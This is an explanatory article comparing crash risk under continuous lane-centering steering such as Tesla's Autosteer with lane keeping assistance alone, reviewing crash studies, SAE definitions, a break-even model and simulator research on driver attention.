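# Does continuous automated steering change crash risk compared with lane keeping assistance alone?

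## What is the difference between lane keeping assistance and continuous steering?

Many cars on sale today have some form of automated steering. Lane keeping assistance steers briefly when the car is about to leave its lane and otherwise leaves the steering to the driver, whereas lane centering steers continuously to hold the car near the middle of the lane while the driver supervises. Tesla's lane centering is called Autosteer. The two systems share most of their parts (a forward camera, software that finds the lane lines, and a motor that acts on the steering) and are often in the same car, so a driver on a motorway may well have to choose between them. It is hard to find out whether that choice changes the chance of a crash, partly because many comparisons that seem to address the question involve a different pair of systems.

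### One drift toward the line

A driver travelling at 65 mph on a straight road with clear markings might look down and let the car drift right at about 1.5 feet per second, or roughly 1 mph. A 6-foot-wide car in the middle of a 12-foot lane has 3 feet to spare on each side, so its tyres would reach the line in about two seconds.

In *Testing and Analysis of Lane Departure Warning and Lane Keeping Assist System*, Nguyen, Famiglietti and colleagues (2021) had a test driver produce drifts of this kind at 45 and 65 mph in a Toyota Corolla, a Honda Civic, a Ford Explorer and a Chevrolet Tahoe. All four cars had lane departure warning, which alerts the driver but leaves the driver to steer the car back. A camera near the rear-view mirror films the road, and a computer picks out the lane lines in the video. On average, the alert came when the car was 1.33 feet from the line, 0.76 seconds before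 it left the lane.

Lane keeping assistance also steers the car with a motor, and some versions use the brakes as well. In the same tests it began to act 1.13 feet from the line and 0.66 seconds before departure. This was a tenth of a second after the warning, too soon for the driver to have reacted first. The push was gentle, with about five degrees of steering and a sideways acceleration that peaked at 0.09 g on average. The outer tyres still crossed the line by 0.14 feet, a little under two inches. If the sideways speed fell steadily over that distance, the system needed somewhat under two seconds to stop the drift. It then stops steering. The driver should be steering before and after the intervention, with hands on the wheel throughout, and can override the motor at any point.

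Those are averages from a flat, straight, well-marked road, and carmakers set their systems to act at different points. NHTSA's *Advancing Driver Assistance Technologies*, a leaflet from the US road safety regulator, describes a car that steers back once it has drifted over the markings. Tesla's *Lane Assist*, a chapter of the Model 3 owner's manual, lists three settings: no help, a warning and corrective steering. On the warning setting, the wheel vibrates only when a front tyre passes over a lane marking. The function works between 40 and 90 mph and stays inactive while the turn signal is on, because the lane change is then deliberate. Heavy rain, low sun or worn paint can stop it from working.

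Lane centering steers continuously rather than only when the car nears a lane marking. The software keeps estimating the car's position between the markings, and the motor corrects small offsets as they arise, so the car barely drifts. The system does this on straights and in curves for as long as it is on, which may be an hour. The driver's hands may still rest on the wheel, but the system normally does the steering.

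Adaptive cruise control would not correct this drift, because it only holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering and requires the driver to stay attentive. Automatic emergency braking, which comes up in nearly every crash study, brakes by itself when a collision ahead is imminent. Like lane keeping assistance, it does nothing for almost all of a drive.

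Drivers also use the two systems differently. IIHS (2024), a research institute funded by US insurers, points out that most drivers leave crash avoidance features on all the time because they hardly notice them. Drivers must choose to turn on partial automation each time, and most do so only occasionally.

### The SAE levels, and who is responsible

The usual scale for driving automation runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). It comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for the car industry. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a feature counts as driving automation only if it performs part or all of the driving task on a sustained basis. Lane keeping assistance and automatic emergency braking don't count because they intervene only briefly in hazardous situations.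 Warnings don't count either, since they automate nothing. In its later guidance on lane keeping displays, SAE International (2024) puts lane keeping assistance at Level 0 and explicitly distinguishes it from lane centering.

Lane centering or adaptive cruise control alone is Level 1, and using both at the same time is Level 2, according to the chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The level depends on which features are in use at a given moment, not on the car, so one car can pass through Levels 0, 1 and 2 on a single commute.

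The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018) reproduces the United Nations regulation on steering equipment, which makes much the same distinction. It separates a "corrective steering function", which acts for a limited time to correct a lane departure, from functions that help the driver keep the lane. One category in this second group holds the car in its lane "for extended periods without further driver command/confirmation".

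The names are much less reliable than the definitions. The introduction to that same regulation gives "Lane Keeping" as an example of automatically commanded steering and uses "Lane Departure Avoidance" for the momentary kind. IIHS uses "lane departure prevention". NHTSA's consumer page contradicts SAE's classification by listing lane keeping assistance, alongside adaptive cruise control, as an example of Level 1. Readers of a crash study therefore need to check how long the motor acts before relying on the label.

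At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver still has to watch the road and the system, and steer or brake when the system does not cope. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the joint edition of the SAE standard, lists steering, speed control, and monitoring of the driving environment as separate parts of the driving task. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets approval rules for systems that provide sustained steering and speed assistance, states that there is "no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle".

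The SAE levels describe what drivers are supposed to do under each design, not whether they do it. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". The levels therefore cannot be used to rank Level 1 and Level 2 by risk.

### Autosteer and Autopilot

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the agency's summary of its investigation into Autopilot, defines Autopilot as Autosteer and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, Tesla's adaptive cruise control, engaged at the same time. According to *Autosteer*, another chapter of Tesla's Model 3 manual, cruise control is active whenever Autosteer is. Drivers can still use cruise control without Autosteer by choosing a setting that requires two presses of a button for steering.

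Autosteer works from 18 to 85 mph, and at lower speeds behind another vehicle. It usually steers toward the centre of the lane. If the cameras cannot find the lane markings, it may infer the lane from the vehicle ahead. Tesla withdrew Autosteer from new cars in 2026. According to the manual, drivers of cars that still have it must keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The car checks this by sensing slight resistance as the wheel turns, and may also use a cabin camera. A driver who repeatedly ignores the car's prompts loses Autosteer for the rest of the drive.

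Taking over the steering cancels Autosteer. On the two-press setting, cruise control stays on, so the car holds its speed while the driver steers. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested instead suspend lane centering while the driver steers, then resume it automatically.

A Tesla with Autosteer can also have lane keeping assistance, so one car can illustrate both sides of the comparison. Autosteer is on for continuous steering, while for lane keeping assistance alone, Autosteer is off, cruise control is on, and the lane departure function is on its corrective setting. With Autosteer off, the car still checks for hands on the wheel if it drifts out of its lane without a turn signal.

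### The comparison that would answer the question

The effect of continuous steering is the difference in crash risk between driving with lane centering on and driving with it off, when the driver, car, road and traffic are the same. With lane centering off, the car has only lane keeping assistance to correct a drift. Automatic emergency braking is available in both cases. Adaptive cruise control has to run in both because Autosteer never runs without it, so in SAE terms this compares Level 2 with Level 1.

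The driver's attention is the one thing the comparison must not hold fixed. If people relax because the car is steering and then miss a stopped lorry, that crash is a consequence of lane centering and should be counted. Requiring drivers to be equally attentive in both cases would remove part of the effect. But if careful people happen to prefer lane centering, the resulting difference in crashes is not an effect of the system, since they would have crashed less anyway.

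Nobody can drive the same mile twice, so researchers compare large groups of miles instead. The following figures are invented.

| | Lane centering on | Lane keeping assistance only |
|---|---|---|
| Limited-access roads | 24 crashes in 80 million miles | 18 crashes in 60 million miles |
| Other roads | 16 crashes in 20 million miles | 32 crashes in 40 million miles |
| All roads | 40 crashes in 100 million miles | 50 crashes in 100 million miles |

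The miles driven measure exposure, the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened. Crash counts mean very little without it. Dividing crashes by miles gives 0.40 crashes per million miles with lane centering and 0.50 without. The rate ratio is therefore 0.80, or 20% fewer crashes per mile with lane centering.

Counts as small as 40 and 50 vary by chance, and a confidence interval shows by how much. It is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. To approximate the interval for this rate ratio, researchers would usually take the natural logarithm of the ratio, add and subtract 1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/50), and convert both results back, which gives a range of 0.53 to 1.21. Because that range includes 1, the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect, or some harm. Ten times as many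 miles and crashes would narrow the range to between 0.70 and 0.91, which excludes 1 and would look like good evidence that lane centering prevents crashes.

In both columns of the table, the crash rate is 0.3 per million miles on limited-access roads (those that drivers enter only by ramps, such as motorways) and 0.8 on other roads. The ratio of 0.80 therefore reflects where people used lane centering, not an effect of the steering. They did more of their lane-centering miles on limited-access roads, where crashes are rarer. Road type is a confounder because it affects both whether the system is in use and the chance of a crash. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias. Studies need to compare crash rates on the same type of road, and then consider whether traffic, weather, drivers or other unrecorded factors also bias the result.

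### Three substitutes

Much of the public argument rests on comparisons that are easier to make than the one above.

Perhaps the most common comparison is between partial automation and manual driving, which differ in both steering and speed control. IIHS notes that adaptive cruise control is associated with longer following distances and fewer lane changes. It might therefore lower the crash rate even if lane centering has no effect or does harm. "Manual" is also a vague baseline, since it can include driving with lane keeping assistance on, with it off, or in a car without it.

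Comparing Autopilot with cruise control alone comes much closer, because speed control is on in both cases. The comparison still requires knowing that lane keeping assistance was on during the cruise-only miles. Drivers also choose when to add the steering, and if they turn it off in roadworks or where lane markings have worn away, the cruise-only miles will be on harder roads. Crashes just after Autosteer turns off are also difficult to classify. If a driver nudges the wheel, cancels Autosteer without noticing, and runs off the road three seconds later with cruise control still on, the crash strictly happened under cruise control alone, though Autosteer clearly contributed. A study needs a rule for such cases, and the choice of rule can change the result.

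MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) compares cars that have the system with cars that do not, using data that carmakers share with NHTSA. The researchers knew which systems the factory had fitted to each car, but not which were on when it crashed. They also had no mileage data, so they used crashes in which the car was struck from behind as a proxy for exposure, assuming that lane systems do not affect those crashes.

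Most people leave lane keeping assistance on, so having the system is nearly the same as using it. Drivers with lane centering may use it for only a small share of their miles. If they use it for a fifth of their miles and it halves the crashes on those miles, the car's total crashes fall by only a tenth, even if those miles were originally as risky as the rest. Other differences between the cars can easily hide an effect of that size. For example, IIHS found that 2018 and 2019 Nissan Rogues with partial automation were also more likely to have better headlights.

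## How many crashes does lane keeping assistance prevent by itself?

Based on the larger American studies, cars with lane keeping assistance have roughly 10% fewer crashes in which a single car runs off the road, and perhaps 25% fewer fatal crashes of this kind. Other published estimates go as high as 60%. The size of this reduction matters because drivers who switch on lane centering would otherwise still have lane keeping assistance.

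### Rear-end crashes in place of mileage

Most of these studies, like MITRE's, have no mileage data, so they use crashes in which another driver hits the car from behind as a stand-in for mileage. This method is called quasi-induced exposure.

*Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes* (Scharber, 2024), a study for NHTSA, illustrates the method with made-up numbers. Suppose the records show 150 road departures and 100 hits from behind for cars with lane keeping assistance, and 2,000 and 1,000 for cars without it. The ratios of road departures to hits from behind are 1.5 and 2, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.75, or 25% fewer road departures. This estimate is right only if other drivers hit both groups from behind equally often per mile.

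### The 60% estimate

*Estimating the Real-World Benefits of Lane Departure Warning and Lane Keeping Assist* (Dean and Riexinger, 2022) gives the highest figure. It estimated that lane keeping assistance prevented 60% ± 16% of crashes in which a car ran off the road or crossed the centre line into oncoming traffic. Lane departure warning alone prevented 3% ± 32%. The data came from 2017 to 2019 crashes in the Crash Investigation Sampling System, a federal database of detailed inspections of a sample of crashes in which a vehicle was towed.

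*Estimating the Real-World Benefits of Lane Departure Warning and Lane Keeping Support*, another version of the paper, adds that the analysis excluded cars that were already skidding and drivers who may have been changing lanes on purpose. It suggests that the gap between the systems may exist because the motor acts before the driver does, and because many drivers switch the warnings off.

The 60% estimate is probably based on few cars. Each crash in the database is weighted by the number of similar crashes it represents nationwide, so the 11,138 cars with lane keeping assistance are a projection from a smaller number of inspected cars. *Estimating the Contributions of Automatic Emergency Braking and Lane Support Systems*, Dean and Riexinger's follow-up with 2020 data, excluded all cases with a weight of 5,000 or more so that a few of them would not determine the results. This reduced the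 weighted lane departure sample from 93,551 people to 75,061. Because each excluded case had a weight of at least 5,000, the difference of 18,490 represents at most three actual people. If the earlier data included similar cases, one or two crashes could have changed the 60% estimate substantially.

### A Swedish study mostly about warnings

*The effectiveness of lane departure warning systems* (Sternlund, Strandroth and colleagues, 2017) applied the same method to 1,853 injury crashes involving Volvos in Sweden, matching the cars by model, model year and whether they had low-speed automatic braking. On roads with speed limits of 70 to 120 km/h and no ice or snow, cars with a lane system had 53% fewer head-on and single-vehicle injury crashes. The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval was an 11% reduction.

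Only 11 of these cars had lane keeping assistance, while 146 had warning alone, so the study provides very little evidence about corrective steering. Its result for warnings and Dean and Riexinger's 3% could be noisy measurements of the same effect, even though they seem inconsistent, because the Swedish interval goes as low as 11% and Dean and Riexinger's margin of error goes as high as 35%.

### Fatal road departures

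Scharber's study is more useful for the baseline, although it covers only fatal crashes. It uses the federal census of fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022 and a trade yearbook that lists each model's equipment. Scharber included only models on which lane keeping assistance was either standard or unavailable, because the crash records do not show whether a car had it as an option. The study also excluded roads with speed limits below 40 mph, where many systems do not work, and roads covered in snow or ice.

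That left 3,509 vehicles. Those with the system had 519 road departures and 318 hits from behind, and those without it had 1,775 road departures and 897 hits from behind, which gives a raw ratio of 0.82. Scharber then adjusted for the driver's age, sex and alcohol use, and for the speed limit, weather, light, vehicle model and year. The adjusted ratio was 0.76, or 24% fewer fatal road departures, with a 95% interval of 2% to 42%.

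The 24% estimate may be too high. Nearly all the cars with lane keeping assistance also had automatic emergency braking, which may have made some crashes survivable. The yearbook did not track lane centering, so part of the 24% may come from lane centering, which this baseline is meant to exclude. Women made up 52% of the drivers hit from behind in cars with lane keeping assistance and 42% in cars without it. In New Zealand, women had more of these crashes per mile than men, and if that holds in the United States, the method overstates how much the equipped cars drove. Blind spot warning, which was more common on the equipped cars, could bias the result the other way.

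Scharber lists earlier studies that covered far more crashes, including a study of GM cars by Leslie and colleagues (2023) and a study of Toyotas by Spicer and colleagues (2021). Neither study mentions lane centering, so both may have the same problem.

| Study | Crashes counted | Reduction with lane keeping assistance (95% interval, where given) |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and Riexinger | Run-off-road and head-on, car towed | 60% (± 16 points) |
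| Scharber | Fatal, single car leaves the road | 24% (2% to 42%) |
| Scharber | Fatal, oncoming vehicles | 33% (11% to 49%) |
| Scharber | Fatal, sideswipe in the same direction | 1% (−47% to 34%) |
| Leslie and colleagues, GM | Single car leaves the road, above 30 mph | 15% |
| Leslie and colleagues, GM | The same, more serious injuries only | 22% |
| Spicer and colleagues, Toyota | Single car leaves the road | 9% (1% to 16%) |

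The 2022 edition of MITRE's study found that cars with lane keeping assistance had 8% fewer road-departure crashes. The study pooled data from eight carmakers and excluded cars with lane centering from this estimate.

A more recent Australian study, by the insurer IAG and Queensland University of Technology, examined 100,000 police-reported collisions and linked lane keeping assistance to "up to" 40% fewer sideswipes, according to Hines (2026) in *New IAG study*. The phrase "up to" suggests that 40% is the top of a range. The American studies of crashes of all severities found only 5% to 8% fewer sideswipes.

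New estimates may also become harder to make, because researchers will soon have few unequipped cars of the same age to use as a comparison. The EU has required lane keeping assistance on all new vehicles since July 2024 (*Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, 2025). Among the 2022 models in Scharber's data, only 11% definitely lacked it.

### Which crashes count as preventable

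Sternlund and colleagues' 53% reduction applies to faster roads without ice or snow. When they counted head-on and single-vehicle injury crashes on all roads and surfaces, the reduction for the same cars was 30%. The systems prevented at least as many crashes, but the percentage was lower because the total included many crashes they were unlikely to prevent.

Estimates also depend on whether a study includes crashes that began with a skid. Sternlund (2020), in *Traffic Safety Potential and Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Support*, cites American police data in which 45% of road departures followed a loss of control. Lane keeping assistance can do little for a car that is already sliding, so a study that includes these crashes will report a smaller percentage of crashes prevented.

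Crash definitions do not fully explain the differences between the estimates. Scharber reran the analysis with the definitions from the three earlier studies, and the estimate rose to between 27% and 30%. Crash severity is a more likely explanation. The GM estimate also rises when it includes only the more serious injury crashes, perhaps because the system makes some crashes milder without preventing them.

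A few published percentages use a different denominator. Dean and Riexinger's follow-up lists an older estimate of 3% for lane keeping assistance, with 23% for fatal injuries. The 23% matches the share of fatal crashes that lane systems could address in IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), so the 3% is almost certainly the share of all crashes they could address. If so, a system that prevents a tenth of those crashes lowers the total by about 0.3%, which a study of total crashes could not detect.

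### Whether the system was on

Most drivers of recent cars leave lane keeping assistance on, but many of the cars in the crash data are older. In 2016, IIHS researchers checked cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service and found the lane system on in 51% of 983 cars (IIHS, *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, 2017). Among the 358 that could steer back into the lane, the figure was 55%, according to Scharber.

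Data from crash recorders are similar. In *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*, Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt examined 150 Hondas that had crashed between 2017 and 2021. The lane keeping system was on in 73 and off in 77, and it had not activated in the last five seconds before any of the crashes. This is weaker evidence against the system than it may seem, because the sample included every type of crash, and a drift that the system corrects does not appear in crash data.

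Use has since risen. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, repeated the dealership check in 2023 on 2,384 cars. Of the cars with a steering function, 76% had it on, 11% had only the warning on and the rest had both off. The share with steering on ranged from 35% of Fords to 97% of Mazdas. Mazdas and Volvos, whose drivers mostly leave it on, each made up about a third of the sample, so the average for all cars on the road may well be lower. Drivers were more likely to leave the system on if turning it off required using a menu instead of a button.

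Scharber suggests dividing the estimated reduction by the share of drivers who use the system. The 24% reduction becomes 44% if 55% of drivers have it on, or 32% if 76% do. This assumes that drivers who switch it off otherwise have the same crash risk as those who leave it on, which nobody has shown.

On the same assumption, even a perfect system would prevent only 55% of the target crashes among equipped cars, because only 55% of systems are switched on. Dean and Riexinger's estimate of 60% is above that limit, though their margin of error extends down to 44%.

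The Australian study surveyed 2,024 drivers of cars with driver assistance, and Hines reports that 60% turn the technology off. IAG had already announced the result in a press release, carried in Telematics Wire's *New study to uncover why drivers are opting out of ADAS tech* (2025), which refers to driver assistance functions in general. Torquecafe specifies "at least one" function. The 60% is therefore not a switch-off rate for lane keeping assistance, because it would include a driver who had turned off only blind spot monitoring.

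In a survey by another Australian insurer, AAMI (2025), 45% of drivers who had turned off or turned down any safety feature named lane departure warning or lane keeping assistance. Haghani, Vij and colleagues (2025) report in *Driver assist technology saves lives* that one in five Australian drivers have switched a feature off. Together, these figures imply that about 9% of drivers whose cars have these lane features have turned one off or down. Surveys depend on what people remember and admit, so the settings that IIHS read from the cars are better evidence.

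### Crashes beyond its reach

Even when a system is on, it will not prevent some crashes. Sternlund's earlier thesis, *The Safety Potential and Effectiveness of Lane Departure Warning Systems*, reviewed fatal single-vehicle and head-on crashes in Sweden and classed 51 of 100 as unintentional drifts. Warnings could have prevented 33 to 38 of them. That estimate is for warnings that drivers respond to, so it does not directly limit how many crashes corrective steering can prevent.

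Many drivers who drift out of their lane cannot respond. IIHS researchers found that 34% of drivers in 631 lane-drift crashes were physically incapacitated, for example asleep or ill. In Scharber's data, alcohol was a factor for about four in ten drivers in fatal road departures. Lane keeping assistance can steer such a driver's car back once, but then it stops steering and the car may drift again.

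The push that Nguyen and colleagues measured may also be too gentle to stop a sharp departure in time. It began about a foot from the line and peaked at 0.09 g on average. A car that veers off at an angle of three degrees at 65 mph moves sideways at about 5 feet per second. Stopping that movement at 0.09 g takes about 4.3 feet, so the car would end up more than 3 feet over the line, which could be too far on a road with a narrow shoulder.

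Lane keeping assistance also works only when its camera can find the lane. Scharber's estimate barely changed after adding roads covered with snow, ice or other material, but this added only 43 vehicles, too few to show much. Sometimes the system does nothing for no obvious reason. NHTSA investigated a crash in which a Honda driver fell asleep and drifted into a roadside crash barrier. The car's recorder showed that the lane systems were on but had issued no warning.

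### Do drivers pay less attention?

Drivers who trust the car to catch a drift might look away more often, but there is very little evidence on whether they do this with lane keeping assistance alone. AAA Foundation's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* used two naturalistic driving studies, but the cars combined lane keeping with adaptive cruise control, so the results cannot show the effect of the steering alone. U.S. DOT's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) tracked drivers' glances over four sessions in a simulator, but it classes its lane keeping system as Level 1, which would mean continuous steering under SAE's definitions.

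NHTSA's *Examining the Effectiveness of Lane Departure Warning and Lane Keep Assist* describes a planned road study that separates the two systems. The plan is for 20 people to drive a car with warning only, lane keeping only, both or neither, with ten two-hour drives in each setting. The researchers plan to measure how close the car comes to the lane line and how often it crosses, but not where the driver is looking.

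The crash estimates offer some indirect reassurance because they reflect how people actually drive these cars. If drivers have become careless about staying in lane, the estimated reductions in road departures already account for the resulting harm. But a driver who looks away may also hit a stopped car ahead, and these studies do not count such crashes.

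## How could continuous steering raise or lower the risk?

Lane keeping assistance doesn't prevent most road departures, which leaves many crashes that continuous steering might prevent. But continuous steering could also cause new crashes, because drivers who no longer have to steer with their eyes and hands may be slower to notice when they need to intervene.

### Reasons to expect fewer crashes

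Lane centering corrects a drift earlier than lane keeping assistance does, so it may help most where there is little room beyond the line. Cicchino (2024) notes in the IIHS study *Convenience or safety system?* that lane keeping assistance struggles when a car leaves its lane close to a roadside object. Continuous steering might keep the car from leaving its lane in the first place. But the two systems use similar sensors, so conditions that prevent one from working will often affect both.

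Unlike a motor, a driver also tires and steers less accurately as a drive goes on. In *Mind the road*, Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) had volunteers steer a simulated car at night for an hour, with gusts of side wind. Their typical (root-mean-square) distance from the lane centre grew from 0.53 metres in the first ten minutes to 0.62 metres in the last ten.

Automatic steering also makes driving less demanding. The same volunteers rated their workload at 8.2 out of 20 when they steered and 7.0 when the car steered. The lower workload could leave drivers less tired when an emergency happens or make them drowsy.

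### Reasons to expect more crashes

A driver who supervises lane centering has to watch for rare failures over a long period. The ability to do this, which psychologists call vigilance, tends to decline the longer a person watches. A more reliable system makes the problem worse, because the driver sees fewer failures and has less reason to watch for the next one.

Taking over may also be harder than steering all along. People who are steering know how they have just turned the wheel, which helps them predict the car's path. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* suggests that automatic steering removes this information and leaves drivers less certain where the car is heading. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers had to avoid an obstacle.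 Those who took over from automatic steering strayed further sideways, and came closer in time to a collision, than those who had been steering throughout.

If the steering fails in a curve, the driver may have very little time to recover. A car travelling at 70 mph around a gentle motorway curve with a radius of 750 metres might have 3 feet between its tyres and the line. If the steering suddenly straightened, the car would move outward relative to the lane by ½(v²/r)t², where v is its speed, r the radius and t the time. It would reach the line in about 1.2 seconds. A driver with their hands in their lap would have to notice the failure, reach for the wheel and turn it within that time.

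Some drivers also misunderstand when the system is steering. Steering by hand cancels Tesla's Autosteer and General Motors' lane centering, but not the Ford and Nissan systems covered in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. In a survey of 1,260 owners, most drivers of each of the four makes believed that their system stayed on when they steered. Many Tesla drivers may therefore not realise that they have cancelled Autosteer.

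Drivers can raise the risk by using lane centering on unsuitable roads. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which some systems could not steer strongly enough for tight curves, such as those on motorway ramps and city streets. The systems could switch off suddenly and let the car leave its lane. A driver may meet such a curve when exiting the motorway after an uneventful hour.

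### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how good a supervisor the driver has to be. Call each moment at which the car will leave its lane unless something steers it a needed correction. Without lane centering, the driver misses a needed correction with probability m0, and lane keeping assistance rescues a share c of those misses. The risk per correction is then:

m0 × (1 − c)

With lane centering, the system fails to make a share s of the corrections, and the driver misses a share m1 of those failures. The risk per correction is:

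s × m1

The two risks are equal when m1 = m0(1 − c)/s.

Suppose, for illustration, that m0 = 0.001, c = 0.1 and s = 0.01. In a million needed corrections, the driver without lane centering misses 1,000, and lane keeping assistance makes 100 of those, which leaves 900. Lane centering fails 10,000 times in the same million, so it is safer if the driver misses fewer than 900 of those failures. The break-even m1 is therefore 0.09, which is 90 times the rate at which the driver misses ordinary corrections without lane centering.

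Only c has much to do with published data. The value of 0.1 roughly matches the 10% reduction in road departures in the larger American studies, and raising it to 0.25 would only lower the break-even point to 0.075. The failure rate matters far more:

| Lane centering fails in | Break-even m1 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 corrections | 0.009 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 |

Continuous steering is safer than lane keeping assistance alone if it fails in fewer than 9 in 10,000 corrections, even if the driver never reacts. On a road where it fails in 1 in 10 corrections, it is safer only if the driver catches more than 99% of the failures. The same system could therefore lower the risk on a motorway and raise it on the ramp, if it fails more often there.

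The model's main weakness is that s and m1 are unlikely to be independent. The American motoring association AAA tested five cars in heavy traffic for *Active Driving Assistance* (2025) and recorded a notable event every nine minutes on average, most often a cut-in by another vehicle or poor lane centering. A driver whose car wanders every few minutes gets more reminders to pay attention than one whose car wanders once a month. Suppose engineers cut s from 0.01 to 0.001, but drivers relax and m1 rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The risk per correction would stay at 0.0005. Reducing s further would eventually lower the risk, because m1 cannot rise above 1.

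In the model, lane keeping assistance also never prevents a lane departure after lane centering fails. That is reasonable when neither system can detect the lane markings, but it overestimates the risk when lane centering has switched off for another reason and the camera still works.

### Hazards that no lane system handles

Neither continuous steering nor lane keeping assistance steers around a stopped truck, a pedestrian or a mattress in the road. If continuous steering makes drivers less attentive to these hazards, it raises the risk of hitting them, and better lane position does not offset that increase.

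Suppose there are h such hazards for every needed correction. The driver misses a share q0 of them without lane centering and q1 with it. Counting every miss equally, lane centering raises the total risk if:

h × (q1 − q0) > m0(1 − c) − s × m1

In the invented example with m1 = 0.05, lane centering reduces missed corrections from 900 to 500 per million. If the same driving includes 10,000 other hazards, missing an extra 4% of them adds 400 misses and cancels the gain. If it includes only 1,000, the driver would have to miss an extra 40% to cancel it. Whether lane centering raises or lowers total misses therefore depends on the mix of hazards, which differs between an empty rural motorway and one with frequent queues.

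Some misses are also more dangerous than others. A car that crosses a lane line often hits nothing, but a car approaching a stopped truck at 65 mph will almost certainly crash if nobody brakes. If a missed hazard were ten times as likely to cause a crash as a missed correction, the 4% in the example would fall to 0.4%. Automatic emergency braking would prevent some of these crashes with or without lane centering, so missed hazards would add less risk, but they would still add some.

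Continuous steering could also lead drivers to miss fewer hazards. If steering by hand uses up attention, a driver relieved of it might spot a stopped truck sooner. This is easier to test with experiments than with crash data.

### Automating the steering separately

In *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*, Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012) tested automatic steering and speed control, separately and together, in a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds. They called the steering function a "lane-keeping system", but it steered continuously, so it was lane centering. The 49 drivers, 44 of them men, each drove the same 45-minute stretch of motorway three times, first manually, then with either adaptive cruise control (25 drivers) or automatic steering (24 drivers), and finally with both. The researchers let them eat, read, listen to the radio or watch a DVD, and measured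 how much of each journey a DVD was running.

| Share of journey with a DVD running | First drive: manual | Second drive: one function | Third drive: both functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed automated first | 3.5% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Steering automated first | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43.7% |

The change from 4.0% to 23.1% is the most relevant result, because those drivers already had adaptive cruise control and gained continuous steering. They also looked at the road ahead less. But the combined drive always came last, and people may have been bored after an hour and a half on the same simulated motorway. The second drive helps to check this, because both groups had driven for equally long. Automating the speed barely changed DVD use, while automating the steering raised it from 1.6% to 18.0%. This suggests the steering mattered, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.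 If the two functions had the same effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

Carsten and colleagues attribute the pattern to a difference between controlling speed and steering. On a clear motorway, keeping a steady speed mostly means reacting to small changes, whereas steering requires looking ahead to see where the road goes. Lane centering therefore removes a reason to watch the road that adaptive cruise control leaves in place.

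The percentages themselves are weak evidence about real driving, because the researchers supplied the DVDs and told participants that the automation was completely reliable, though they also asked them to take as much care as on a real road. Nothing went wrong during the drives, so the experiment measured attention but not the ability to avoid a crash.

Scanlon and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by holding the simulator's speed at 80 km/h in both conditions, so that only the steering differed, and by varying which condition came first. Each of the 28 participants spent an hour steering and an hour supervising while the car steered. In every ten-minute block, measured eye closure was two to three times as high when the car steered. Brain recordings also suggested lower vigilance. Participants did not report being significantly sleepier, so they may not have noticed the difference.

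Yet participants spotted hazards equally well in both conditions. They had to press a button whenever a parked car stuck out into the lane, and they responded correctly about 99% of the time, with no clear difference in how quickly they responded. The task was probably too easy to reveal a problem. A badly parked car appeared roughly every 40 seconds and stayed in view until the driver passed it, while a driver on a real motorway may go for weeks without meeting a stopped truck. Scanlon and colleagues adapted the task from a harder 40-minute version by Greenlee and colleagues, in which drivers using partial automation became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones, while manual drivers did not.

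Both simulator comparisons used unaided steering as the baseline, not lane keeping assistance. This probably matters little for the attention results, because lane keeping assistance rarely acts. It matters more for the lane position results, because occasional corrections would have helped the manual drivers stay in their lane.

### Seeing a hazard and reacting late

A driver can notice a hazard early and still respond late. Lee and colleagues had 48 people drive through a simulated town at 30 mph, both manually and with hands-off partial automation, after telling them that the system could not respond to hazards. When a pedestrian stepped out or an oncoming car turned across the road, drivers looked at the hazard about equally early in both conditions, but with automation they began to brake or steer 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later. At 30 mph, a car travels 9 to 14 metres in that time.

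Some of this delay may come from how reactions were measured. Any turn of the wheel by more than 2 degrees counted as a reaction, so some of the ordinary steering of people driving manually may have been counted. The automation also controlled speed, so the delay cannot be attributed to automated steering alone. By contrast, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2012), in *Highly automated driving, secondary task performance and driver state*, reported that simulator drivers responded well to incidents under automation.

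*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments with 106 Volvo employees on a test track in Sweden. In two of them, 76 drivers used a car that steered itself and followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h for half an hour. The vehicle ahead then swerved to reveal a stationary balloon car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds away. The drivers' car neither braked nor warned them. Although the researchers had explained that the driver was responsible and that the system had limits, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

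Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not reduce collisions. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reanalysed data from the same 76 drivers and found that 9 of the 30 who were required to hold the wheel hit the object, compared with 12 of the 46 who were not. None of the 21 who hit it braked, and about half never began to steer.

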